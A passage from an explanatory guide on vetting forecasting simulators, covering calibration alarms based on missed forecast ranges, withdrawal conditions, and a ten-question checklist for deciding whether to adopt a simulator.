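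Calibration needs a separate alarm, based on how many outcomes miss the forecast's 90% range. A reliable range should miss about 5 outcomes in 50. If the misses are independent, it has only a 2.5% chance of missing ten or more, so ten is a reasonable trigger. But if the true miss rate has doubled to 20%, the chance that 50 forecasts will set off the alarm is only 56%. Collecting 50 outcomes takes seven weeks for a daily weather forecast, about two seasons for a weekly flu forecast, and 200 years for an election held every four years.

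The conditions for withdrawing a simulator should be written down before it goes into use, while nobody has a reason to defend it. A city might switch to the national weather service's free forecast immediately if an input fails its range check, and also after ten misses in 50 or two months of worse scores than the free forecast. It has to keep receiving the free forecast so that it can switch when needed.

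### A checklist for any simulator

The questions that can rule out a simulator fastest come first.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Could any forecast change the decision? | Don't buy one |
| 2. Will someone record the outcome in a form that can settle whether the forecast was right? | Use the simulator only to suggest ideas for testing elsewhere |
| 3. Has anyone forecast this quantity live, this far ahead, with skill? | Reject the claim until the supplier has a stored record that shows it |
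| 4. Does it beat the best free forecast, and what the user already knows, at this lead time? | Use the free forecast |
| 5. Did the supplier store the forecasts before the outcomes, using the current version? | Run a live trial, and expect lower scores than in past tests |
| 6. Does the record contain enough independent cases? | Treat the ranking as unsettled |
| 7. Are the probabilities calibrated near cost ÷ loss? | Recalibrate, then check on later cases |
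| 8. Has it worked on withheld events like the ones that matter most? | Keep another forecast or a wide safety margin for those events |
| 9. If it will guide a choice between actions, has it predicted the effects of such actions before? | Use it to forecast, but not to choose |
| 10. Are input checks, a fallback and a written withdrawal condition in place? | Delay its use until they are |
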